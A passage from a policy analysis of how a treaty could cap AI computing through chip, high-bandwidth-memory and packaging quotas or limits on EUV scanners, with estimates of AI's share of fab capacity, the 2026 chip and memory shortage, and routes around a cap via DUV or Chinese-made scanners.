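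A TPP quota also gives designers less reason to aim just below a threshold. The Bureau introduced performance limits in 2022 and tightened them a year later, after learning that chips outside the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Under a quota, a chip with 1% less TPP uses 1% less of the allowance. But the treaty would still need a minimum TPP below which chips don't count, or it would cover every phone. Companies could then build clusters from chips just under the minimum.

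One advantage of capping HBM is that few companies make it. The three main makers do most of the complex manufacturing in a handful of facilities in East Asia, according to *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. Most leading AI chips use HBM. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and calls HBM joined to a processor by CoWoS packaging "the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips". It cites Patel's estimate that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

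Memory makers also produce HBM separately from the processor, and AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* says this is why governments can target it at all. An inspector at a memory plant would not need to know which accelerator a stack was going into.

A cap on HBM should count gigabytes rather than stacks, because a limit on stacks would reward companies for building taller ones. The draft treaty's figures imply 80 gigabytes per H100, so 10 million H100s would need 800 million gigabytes of HBM. But a designer could pair the same 80 gigabytes with a faster processor, which would increase computing power without adding memory.

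The treaty would also have to define HBM. US controls use memory bandwidth density, which is the gigabytes a stack can transfer each second divided by its area in square millimetres. The strictest controls apply above 3.3. According to CSIS, that threshold allows some sales to China of HBM2, which dates from 2016, but blocks more advanced versions. A similar definition could keep older memory out of a cap.

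Any HBM cap would need to start with an inventory of existing stock, because companies can store memory and use it later. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before American controls took effect in December 2024.

Packaging first joins the processor and its memory in one object. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. The packaging plant would be a convenient place to record both the TPP and the gigabytes of memory in each unit, whichever the quota used. A simple count of packages would be a poor quota, since one package can contain several times as much silicon as another.

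### Accelerators without HBM

Some AI chips keep their data in SRAM, memory built into the processor, so a cap on HBM would not cover them. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes SRAM as extremely fast but low in density, so each chip can hold only a small amount of data. A 100-gigabyte AI model would fit on two H100s but would need 200 chips with half a gigabyte of SRAM each.

Qualcomm (2026), which sells AI chips itself, says SRAM-based accelerators suit a narrow range of tasks, while HBM-based ones are versatile. SRAM works very well for a language model's feed-forward layers, which use a fixed set of stored numbers. Qualcomm says it is badly suited to the attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones and need memory that grows with the length of the text. Qualcomm also says that spreading a large model over many chips requires a large investment and makes the system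 complex.

An HBM cap would therefore cover most AI computing today but might cover less over time. If HBM became scarce, companies would have a strong reason to move what they could to SRAM, probably starting with some of the work of running finished models. Training would be harder to move because it needs much more memory.

Other chips use GDDR, the ordinary memory of graphics cards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule already accounts for this by limiting a chip's "total DRAM bandwidth", which includes HBM and GDDR. But an accelerator that relied on SRAM, which is not DRAM, could score low on this measure and still have a very high TPP. A cap on GDDR would catch more AI chips but would also affect gaming PCs. TPP covers all these designs regardless of memory, so it is the better main unit. HBM would be more useful as a second count to check against it.

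### Finding out what a chip can do

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant and x-ray some of them. Inspectors would learn much less from a truckload of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside, but say inspectors could easily distinguish AI chips from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. Both claims can be true if inspectors can examine the inside of the package or the design.

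Even the company that makes a chip may not know how powerful the final product will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US rule that followed the discovery of TSMC-made dies in Huawei's AI processors, gives several reasons. Customers may lie about performance. Their contracts may forbid the manufacturer from analysing the design file, which can also be hard to interpret. A customer can also order a die just small enough to avoid suspicion and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

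The Bureau therefore prefers facts that are easier to check. The manufacturer knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. The rule presumes that certain chips made with advanced processes are controlled AI chips, but the manufacturer can overcome this presumption, for example by working with a designer that the US government trusts.

Another, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, is a statement from the packaging company that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The count covers the whole package, so splitting a processor into several small dies doesn't lower it.

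The rule was still in effect in mid-2026, according to another law firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026). A product-level cap could work in much the same way, by counting every large chip from an advanced fab against the quota unless its maker proved that it was not an AI accelerator. Transistor counts alone would not identify accelerators, because some of Apple's Mac processors have more than 100 billion transistors. The US rule deals with this by including Apple on its list of 33 approved designers. An international agreement would need a list that China also accepted.

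Chipmakers already have to report some of the necessary information. For designers who are not yet on the approved list but meet certain conditions, they must report each quarter who designed the AI chips they sold, the product names and the number sold. Inspectors could ask for the same report on every customer and compare it with design files and packaging records, though chipmakers would worry about revealing trade secrets.

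Tests on finished chips would provide separate evidence. Under the 2026 export rule, an independent laboratory must check every shipment to China and may test a sample of its choosing. It measures TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. Legal thresholds for these measures can be quite specific. The law firm Pillsbury describes a US tariff on chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The tariff also covers a second, even narrower range of TPP.

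But a test measures only how a chip performs during the test. A manufacturer could use software to limit a chip's speed and remove the limit after the inspection, so the laboratory would also have to compare the silicon with the design file. The laboratories under the US rule must also be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. China would be very unlikely to accept that for a quota on its own chips, so the two governments would need to agree on laboratories or each test the same samples.

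## Which products lose out when scanners are capped

A quota on AI chips is designed to spare phone makers. A cap on EUV scanners would shrink the manufacturing capacity that AI companies share with makers of phones, PCs, servers and cars, so how precisely it targets AI depends on which of these companies end up with fewer chips. AI now uses a large part of that capacity, which helps the case for a scanner cap, but AI companies are also the buyers best able to keep their share when supply is tight.

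### How much leading-edge capacity AI uses

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the logic wafers made with 3–5 nm processes. For every wafer of their AI processors, there was capacity for about seven wafers of other chips.

To get the 12%, Epoch AI first estimated the world's supply of these wafers from TSMC's revenue. Fabs make a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, so Epoch AI counted wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, an estimated 3.2–3.5 million. It then used each company's chip sales, die sizes and yields to calculate how many wafers the chips had needed, and added an allowance for Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. The four designers' 12% share is about 400,000 wafers.

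The 12% figure is probably too low as a measure of all AI computing. Epoch AI leaves out the ordinary processors (CPUs) and networking chips in AI servers, as well as accelerators from companies such as Meta and Microsoft. The other 88% also includes any capacity that stood idle, so it doesn't measure the share used for phone and PC chips.

SemiAnalysis has much higher figures for TSMC's 3 nm process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), using a demand model from March, estimates AI's share of output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

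The two organisations measured different things, so their figures do not show that AI's share rose fivefold in a year. Chiam and colleagues include CPUs and networking chips for AI servers. They also count only the 3 nm process family, which AI companies are adopting as phone makers start to leave it. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 5 nm-class process, which Epoch AI's total covers, while Rubin uses 3 nm. Apple is moving its phone chips to 2 nm, which removes them from the 3 nm figures, but they still need EUV scanners.

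TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2026 allow a rough estimate for all its leading-edge processes together. According to the Chinese transcript of its earnings call in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, 2 nm brought in 8% of wafer revenue, 3 nm 33% and 5 nm 28%, a total of 69%. Suppose that AI accounted for 60% of the 3 nm revenue and none of the 2 nm revenue, since Patel says Apple has most of this year's 2 nm output. The answer then depends on how much of the 5 nm revenue came from AI:

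none of it: (0.6 × 33) / 69 ≈ 29%

all of it: (0.6 × 33 + 28) / 69 ≈ 69%

Both extremes are unrealistic. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips this year, so AI must use a good deal of 5 nm capacity, but other customers use it too. About half seems a reasonable guess for AI's share of leading-edge revenue in late 2026.

Even an exact figure for AI's share of wafers would only approximate its share of scanner time. TSMC's improved 3 nm process needs far fewer EUV layers than its first version, according to Chiam and colleagues, so two 3 nm wafers can need different numbers of EUV passes. A full count would also have to include the scanners that print DRAM.

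### Who gives up their wafers

Suppose fabs make 100 leading-edge wafers, 60 for AI and 40 for everything else, and a cap removes 25 of them. If every buyer takes the same percentage cut, AI loses 15 wafers and the others lose 10. Precision is 15 / 25, or 60%, the same as AI's original share.

If the fabs sell to the highest bidder and AI companies always outbid the other buyers, AI companies keep all 60 wafers, the other buyers get 15 instead of 40, and precision is zero. A tighter cap would reduce AI computing only once the other buyers had no wafers left.

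| AI's share before the cap | Precision with equal cuts | AI outbids everyone, cap removes 25% | AI outbids everyone, cap removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| 86% | 86% | 44% | 72% |

In practice, most buyers would probably give up something. Suppose that when wafers become more expensive, other buyers cut their orders four times as steeply as AI companies do. (The factor of four is only an illustration.) For a small cut, precision would be

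with AI at 60%: 60 / (60 + 4 × 40) ≈ 27%

with AI at 86%: 86 / (86 + 4 × 14) ≈ 61%

A freeze on the number of scanners could slow AI even less than the table suggests, because it would prevent future growth but leave existing capacity in place. Suppose that without a freeze, fabs would have expanded from 100 wafers to 130, with AI growing from 60 to 90. If every fab obeyed the freeze and output stayed at 100, AI companies that outbid all other buyers would still get 90 wafers, a 50% increase, and the other buyers would drop from 40 to 10.

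Epoch AI thinks bidding roughly describes how fabs chose their customers for logic in 2024 and 2025, when AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding others but had to wait for new capacity to get more HBM and packaging. Chiam and colleagues say AI customers have clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. AI chips are larger and more complex, so TSMC can charge more for them, and they account for most of its growth.

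Patel describes TSMC's allocation of capacity as less like an auction. TSMC has not raised its prices as memory makers have. Nvidia got most of the 3 nm supply partly by ordering early and signing non-cancellable contracts. TSMC also prefers steady customers, and it was keener to make Amazon's Graviton CPU than its Trainium AI chip. Patel doesn't expect TSMC to throw Apple off the 2 nm process, but thinks TSMC might supply slightly less than Apple orders. It could also ask Apple to pay in advance, as Nvidia, Google and Amazon do.

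This would soften a cap's effect on phone makers, at least for a while, but their position is weakening. SemiAnalysis estimates that phones' share of TSMC's revenue has fallen from 46% to 29%, and projects that Apple's share of the newest process will fall from nearly 100% at 3 nm to under 50% at 2 nm.

Buyers who can't get enough capacity at TSMC can still try other chipmakers. In February, TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026) reported that customers had booked all of TSMC's 3 nm capacity through 2027 and that some were considering Samsung and Intel. A worldwide scanner cap would limit those companies too, so switching to them would help buyers much less.

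### What happened in the 2026 shortage

The 2026 chip shortage shows which buyers lose out when chips are scarce. It is only a partial test of a cap on scanners, because scanners did not cause it. Patel blames a lack of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory area where chipmakers install their equipment, and so do Chiam and colleagues.

Phone makers lost out quickly. Worldwide smartphone shipments fell 22% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, the largest fall IDC has recorded in any quarter, according to its *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted a 20% drop and the lowest third quarter in 14 years, according to Singh's *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (2026). Both firms blame memory, which IDC says costs about 350% more than last year.

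The damage fell mostly on cheap phones, for reasons Patel had explained in March. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of memory, which used to cost Apple around $50. If the price tripled, the phone would cost about $100 more to make, which is unwelcome but manageable on a $1,000 product. Memory makes up more of the cost of a cheap phone, and its maker has less profit to absorb an increase. By autumn only Apple and Samsung were gaining market share, according to *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026). Other companies cut the memory in their phones or withdrew cheap models.

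Patel thought phone sales might drop 27% for the year, from 1.1 billion to 800 million, but this forecast was too gloomy. In late November, Counterpoint expected a fall of 13.9% in 2026 and another 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). The 2026 figure is close to the 10–15% decline in consumer devices that Chiam and colleagues had assumed.

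PC sales also fell, but the figures are harder to interpret. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) put third-quarter shipments at 62.7 million, down 20.1%, and Kobie (2026), in *Gartner*, reported a fall of nearly a quarter. Sellers had stocked up earlier in the year to avoid price rises, so some of the missing sales had already happened. The second-quarter decline was only 3.8%. IDC still expects PC prices to stay well above last year's.

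Leading-edge logic tells a different story. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC had revenue of $33.1 billion, according to AP's *TSMC* (2025), and phones accounted for 30% of it, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A year later, phones' share was down to 21%, but revenue had grown to $46.7 billion:

phones in 2025: 0.30 × 33.1 ≈ $9.9 billion

phones in 2026: 0.21 × 46.7 ≈ $9.8 billion

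TSMC's phone revenue hardly changed while the world's phone shipments fell by a fifth. TSMC may have made somewhat fewer wafers for phones, since newer processes cost more per wafer. But premium phones, which use the most advanced chips, were still selling fairly well, and memory better explains the drop in cheap phones.

Because TSMC was expanding, it could also supply more AI chips without taking many wafers from phones. Revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI accelerators along with server and PC processors, rose by about $13 billion, which was 95% of TSMC's growth. Under a scanner freeze, much of that extra supply would have had to come from wafers meant for other customers, so the 2026 figures probably understate how much phone makers would lose under a lasting cap.

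### How HBM displaces ordinary memory

Memory is the clearest case of AI taking capacity from other products, because HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as one of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4. Memory makers are adding DRAM capacity, but most of the increase goes to HBM.

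The same article makes it possible to estimate how much capacity HBM uses in total. It calculates that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7% of all DRAM, measured in bits, and that this equals nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. HBM is therefore about 9% of DRAM bits (7% / 0.8). At three times the wafer capacity per bit, it takes up nearly a quarter of the wafers:

(9 × 3) / (9 × 3 + 91) ≈ 23%

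On these figures, consumer devices use about 28% of DRAM bits. Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said the same month that these devices account for more than half of memory demand. Patel may have included flash storage or used older figures, but the gap is too large to place much confidence in either number.

If the article's figures are about right, halving HBM production would free enough wafers to increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by about 13% of total demand, nearly as much as the roughly 14% freed by halving shipments of consumer devices. An HBM quota could therefore help phone buyers by relieving much of the phone makers' shortage, whereas a scanner cap could worsen the shortage by limiting how much DRAM capacity memory makers could add.

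HBM causes only part of the shortage. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for several years, according to Patel, and new ones take about two years to build. AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's Vera CPU comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor, and none of that would count toward an HBM quota.

Some evidence also suggests that AI buyers don't always outbid other buyers. Ordinary DRAM became so expensive in 2026 that memory makers could earn at least as much from it as from HBM. Chiam and colleagues think HBM customers will have to pay more in 2027 to get additional wafers. But other buyers benefit only partly, because much of the demand for ordinary DRAM also comes from AI companies.

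### If AI takes nearly all of the capacity

Supporters of a scanner cap can fairly reply that its precision should improve as AI grows. If AI companies have already outbid every buyer they can, they can take few more wafers from others, so a cap will have to reduce AI computing. In the table above, a cap that removes a quarter of the wafers has a precision of zero when AI uses 60% of them and a precision of 44% when AI uses 86%.

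Judging by the figures for 3 nm, this could happen fairly soon. Chiam and colleagues expect phone makers to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. Sohail, in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, puts output at 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, or 2.1 million a year at that rate. Phones would use about a fifth of that. If AI companies took all of the phone makers' wafers, their 3 nm supply would grow by only about a third, and they would still need enough memory and packaging to use them.

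Patel goes further and says it is now "sort of impossible" for more capacity to shift from phones and PCs to AI, which seems too strong. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the phone wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin processors, and Patel himself expects falling phone sales to free more memory for AI.

A high AI share of 3 nm wafers is also a poorer guide to AI's share of scanner use in general. Some of the expected rise to 86% comes from phone makers moving to 2 nm, where Patel expects Apple to have close to half of the output next year. TSMC plans to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027. It is also converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, and it can shift some work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. If new scanners stopped arriving, TSMC could use the same methods to favour AI customers, and companies that depend on 5 nm would have to compete for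 the remaining capacity. So AI would probably need to take most of the capacity on several processes, and perhaps much of the DRAM too, before a scanner cap became precise.

By then the remaining users might also be the ones who can least do without new chips. People can keep an old phone for another year, and many did in 2026. Krueger expects consumers to lose little, which may be right for these people but is less convincing for someone who needs a first phone and can't find a cheap one. Banks, hospitals and universities need server processors and networking chips, but they buy far fewer than AI companies do and would struggle to outbid them. Carmakers are also starting to depend on these manufacturing processes, since TSMC finished qualifying a version of its 3 nm process for cars in 2025.

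Servers are an especially hard case because the same CPU can run a hospital's records or coordinate a group of AI agents. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that AI agents are increasing demand for CPUs. Some of the CPU wafers removed by a cap would therefore have gone to AI and others to hospitals, but nobody could tell which by examining the wafers. Negotiators could reserve capacity for non-AI chips, but they would need to know where the chips went after leaving the fab.

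## How much AI computing a scanner cap would limit

Negotiators choosing a ceiling for scanners would need to know how much AI computing it allows. That depends on the conversion factor, the amount of AI computing that one scanner can yield in a year. Patel's figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips are enough to estimate it. Filling a gigawatt of data centre with them takes about 2 million EUV passes, and Patel assumes that a scanner handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

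passes per scanner in a year: 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000

scanners per gigawatt: 2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5, so one scanner yields nearly 0.3 gigawatts a year. If governments froze the world's stock at the 314 working machines that ASML counted in June, the limit would be

314 / 3.5 ≈ 90 gigawatts a year

This is an upper bound, because it assumes AI gets every EUV pass and leaves none for phones, PCs or ordinary memory. If AI got half of the passes, a freeze would still allow 45 gigawatts a year. Patel expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026 and said OpenAI had ended 2025 with roughly two gigawatts in total. A complete halt to scanner deliveries would therefore leave a lot of room for AI to grow.

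The factor also gives an estimate of how much computing power hidden scanners could supply. Seven could supply about two gigawatts of chips in a year, as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though their owner would also need a secret fab to run them in. Twenty could supply nearly six gigawatts. Inspectors who can reliably find only groups of twenty or more might therefore miss enough scanners to equip a leading AI company.

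### How reliable the estimate is

Patel's 75 wafers an hour is well below ASML's ratings, mainly because the ratings assume a modest dose of light. ASML specifies at least 170 wafers an hour for the NXE:3400C, a model from 2019, at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, and at least 135 at 30 millijoules. Each wafer thus takes about 21.2 seconds at the lower dose and 26.7 at the higher one. If exposure time rises in proportion to the dose, each millijoule adds about 0.55 seconds, and moving and aligning the wafer takes the other 10.2 seconds. At 75 wafers an hour, a wafer takes 48 seconds:

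(48 − 10.2) / 0.55 ≈ 69 millijoules per square centimetre

So Patel's rate fits an older scanner working at more than twice the dose in the specification, or one working at a lower dose with frequent pauses. It looks low for the NXE:3800E, which ASML rates at 220 wafers an hour. If the average across all scanners were 110 wafers an hour, the 314 machines could supply about 132 gigawatts a year. The 90-gigawatt figure therefore assumes the largest possible share of passes for AI, but not the highest possible scanner speed.

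Actual use can also be far below either number. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported that chipmakers processed about 2.5 million wafers with EUV in 2019, when they had around 38 of the main production model. That is about 66,000 wafers per machine, a ninth of Patel's rate. Chipmakers were just starting to use EUV in volume, so the 2019 rate is a poor guide to a busy fab in 2026, but it shows that a scanner's output depends heavily on how its owner uses it.

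The amount of EUV used for memory is another weak point in the estimate. The 3 nm wafers account for 1.1 million of the 2 million passes. If the 6,000 wafers at 5 nm also need 20 passes each, the remaining 780,000 passes go to 170,000 DRAM wafers, or between four and five each. Some memory makers are only beginning to use EUV in production and may need fewer passes per wafer. If memory used no EUV, a gigawatt would require only about two scanners, and the freeze would allow roughly 150 gigawatts a year.

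### How a fixed number of scanners yields more

A cap on the number of scanners would limit chip output less if scanners became faster, and existing machines can be sped up too. ASML (2023) demonstrated 185 wafers an hour on the NXE:3600D, which it rates at 160. Klaus Hummler, an ASML engineer, attributes the higher power of a later light source to better tin droplets, a stronger laser, a better mirror for collecting the light and finer control of the plasma. A registry that recorded only serial numbers would not show changes like these.

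Newer machines will be faster still. ASML plans to raise the power of its light source from 600 to 1,000 watts, according to Evertiq. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a projection that machines will eventually process 400–500 wafers an hour.

A fab can also use fewer EUV passes per wafer, as TSMC did when it improved its 3 nm process. A cap would give it more reason to do so, because it could print some layers with repeated DUV exposures and save its EUV time for the layers that need it most. But JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's chief financial officer in September wrote that EUV use per chip is increasing, according to KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. The number of EUV passes per wafer, which is part of the conversion factor, could therefore rise or fall.

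The amount of AI computing a scanner cap would allow also depends on yield. If a fab got 10% more working dies from each 3 nm wafer, a gigawatt of AI computing would take 50,000 of these wafers instead of 55,000, which would save 100,000 scanner passes.

The table applies some illustrative changes to Patel's estimate.

| Change | EUV passes per gigawatt | Scanners per gigawatt | Most that 314 scanners could supply in a year |
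|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 million | 3.5 | 90 GW |
| 10% more working dies per 3 nm wafer | 1.90 million | 3.3 | 94 GW |
| 15 passes per 3 nm wafer instead of 20 | 1.73 million | 3.0 | 104 GW |
| Scanners 50% faster | 2.00 million | 2.3 | 135 GW |
| All of these | 1.65 million | 1.9 | 163 GW |

The 50% matches the planned increase from 220 to 330 wafers an hour. Not every scanner would achieve that increase by 2030, since many of the 314 are older models that owners can only partly upgrade.

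Even the last row understates the growth in AI computing, because it measures electricity in gigawatts, and each generation of chips does more computing per gigawatt. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its accelerators about every two years. Some of this gain comes from putting more silicon in each unit, which takes more EUV passes, but much of it does not. Nvidia makes Hopper and Blackwell on the same generation of process, so finer printing cannot explain Blackwell's twentyfold advantage on some large models. If computing per gigawatt only doubled by 2030, the same scanners would, in the last row's case, supply more than three times as much AI computing as they can now.

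### Counting machines, rated speed or passes

A cap on the number of machines encourages owners to get more out of each one, much as limits on missile launchers encouraged countries to put more warheads on each missile. Negotiators could instead weight scanners by their rated speed. An NXE:3600D would then count as 160 and an NXE:3800E as 220, so a fab that replaced a 3600D with a 3800E would use 38% more of its allowance on that machine. Inspectors would have to check for upgrades as well as read serial numbers. The weighting would also be somewhat arbitrary, because two models may compare differently at the doses fabs use in production.

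Alternatively, the cap could fall as scanners improve. If their average speed rose by 50%, the cap would have to drop from 314 scanners to about 209 to keep the number of passes constant. Owners might accept this if they could retire their oldest and slowest scanners first, but someone would still have to decide which countries lose a third of their scanners.

A limit on the number of EUV passes avoids both problems. At Patel's rate, 314 scanners make about 186 million passes a year, and a limit set at that number would still hold if the machines became faster. By 2019, ASML was publishing a running total of wafers processed with EUV, but a treaty would need figures for each machine.

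A binding limit on passes would, however, give fabs a strong incentive to use fewer passes per wafer and improve their yields.

### Existing scanners and new deliveries

Scanners last a long time, so stopping deliveries limits growth in capacity but doesn't reduce existing capacity for many years. Patel expects chipmakers to still be using machines from around 2020 at the end of the decade. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) suggests that regular maintenance could extend the lives of DUV scanners to 30 years.

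The effect of a limit on deliveries depends on how many scanners ASML would otherwise deliver. In March, Patel expected about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. ASML's plans now exceed that forecast. According to KSL, it can make at least 80 in 2027, aims for a 30% increase in 2028 and is looking for ways to exceed 110 that year. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

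Patel had thought suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, would limit expansion. JPMorgan's analysts now think the limit is how fast ASML can assemble the machines, which is probably easier to fix. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. TradingView's *Key facts*, an AI-generated summary of Reuters reports, gives 2029 as the opening date for the campus's first phase.

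Suppose the world starts 2027 with 314 working scanners, owners retire none, and ASML delivers 80 in 2027 and 110 in each later year. The next table compares this scenario with a cap of 70 deliveries a year and with a complete freeze.

| End of year | ASML's plans | 70 deliveries a year | No deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 394 | 384 | 314 |
| 2028 | 504 | 454 | 314 |
| 2029 | 614 | 524 | 314 |
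| 2030 | 724 | 594 | 314 |

A cap of 70 would barely matter in 2027. It would leave the stock 10% smaller than under ASML's plans by the end of 2028, and 18% smaller by the end of 2030. The effect on chips would come later, because a new scanner takes many months to install and the wafers then take months to become accelerators. A cap of 110 would have no effect unless ASML exceeded its plans. The freeze would leave the stock 57% smaller by the end of 2030, although faster machines could make up part of the difference.

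AI computing could still grow under a freeze on scanners, because the existing scanners would keep printing chips and data centres would keep adding them to the chips they already have. At 45 gigawatts a year, data centres could install another 135 gigawatts in three years, minus whatever they retired.

In the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress from growth in computing power and research labour, an earlier halt to computing growth causes a much longer delay. One run from early 2026 tested a stricter policy than a scanner freeze, in which the computing used for experiments and training stops growing. Without a halt, the model predicted that AI would be able to take over an AI company's coding work in 2030. A halt at the start of 2027 delayed this to 2039, while a halt at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year, to March 2031.

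The difference is large because a halt removes future growth but leaves existing computers running. In a simplified version of the model, growth in computing for experiments accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Losing that growth slows progress gradually, as the missing computers add up. By 2029, the model's researchers are so close to automating coding that they need little further growth in computing.

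The exact dates deserve little confidence because they depend on one set of assumptions. If AI is now progressing faster than the model assumed, a halt in 2027 would cause a delay of less than nine years. The general lesson seems sound, and it counts against a cap on deliveries that begins to matter only in 2028 or 2029. A scanner freeze would also cause a shorter delay than the model's complete halt starting on the same date, because computing would continue to grow.

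### Advanced chips from DUV scanners

An EUV count does not include chips that fabs make entirely with DUV scanners. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023, explains how far this older technology can go. The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure is

feature size = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and can't go below 0.25. An immersion DUV scanner has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so its limit is about 35.7 nanometres. A line and the gap beside it together take up twice that, or about 71 nanometres.

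TSMC's 5 nm process needs lines that repeat every 28 nanometres. A technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning gets there by printing a pattern four times as coarse, repeating every 112 nanometres, and then using further steps to turn each printed line into four. The scanner has to print features of 56 nanometres:

k₁ = 56 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.39

This is well above 0.25, so physics does not prevent a fab from making 5 nm chips without EUV. Cost and yield are the bigger obstacles. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. It also estimates that a Chinese fab needs 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

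China has plenty of these machines. The same think tank estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2024. In theory, these could support several million 7 nm wafers if each machine made up to 2.4 million passes a year. China's actual output of AI chips is far smaller than that capacity would allow, partly because China also lacks memory and packaging. Huawei shipped about 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, mostly with dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect, and aims for 1.6 million logic dies in 2026.

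Overall, the think tank puts China's production at 1–2% of the capacity of the chip industry led by the United States. If AI computing follows the same proportions, the coverage of an EUV cap is now about

100 / (100 + 2) ≈ 98%

If Chinese output rose tenfold while production under the cap stayed level, coverage would fall to 100 / 120, or about 83%. The cap would still cover most new AI computing, but China would have a growing supply outside it.

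Other countries could do the same. Patel's interviewer suggested that if EUV became scarce, TSMC could make AI chips on its old 7 nm lines and perhaps add another 50 or 100 gigawatts. Patel said this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but thought it unlikely. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so a large AI model has to run on more chips. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, but only about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack and a tenth of that between racks. A new 7 nm chip could include some of the improvements in recent designs, but not all.

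Extending the cap to DUV scanners would close the gap but make the cap considerably less precise, because these machines print most of the layers in phone and car chips. According to SemiAnalysis, some DUV scanners without immersion could also make 7 nm chips, so extending the cap only to immersion machines would leave a slower and more expensive route open.

### Chinese-made scanners

China's advanced fabs still depend on scanners from ASML, but Chinese companies are trying to build their own. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that a state-owned firm, Shanghai Aishengna, plans to make five immersion DUV scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. Patel guesses that Chinese companies might make about 100 DUV scanners a year by 2030, though he calls this "a shot in the dark".

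Some Chinese machines also rely on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that China's flagship DUV scanner uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. This strengthens the case for a registry that also covers optics.

Chinese EUV is much further behind. As of August, the prototype scanner first reported in December 2025 had not made any chips, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has confirmed that China is developing the technology, WinFuture reported in October (*Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

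The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source. The company says the source is 90% Chinese-made, but it produces only 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's current sources produce 600 watts. If throughput is proportional to source power, a scanner with the Chinese source would process five or six wafers an hour under the conditions in which ASML's processes 220. A hundred such scanners would match the output of two or three ASML machines and supply less than one gigawatt of AI chips a year.

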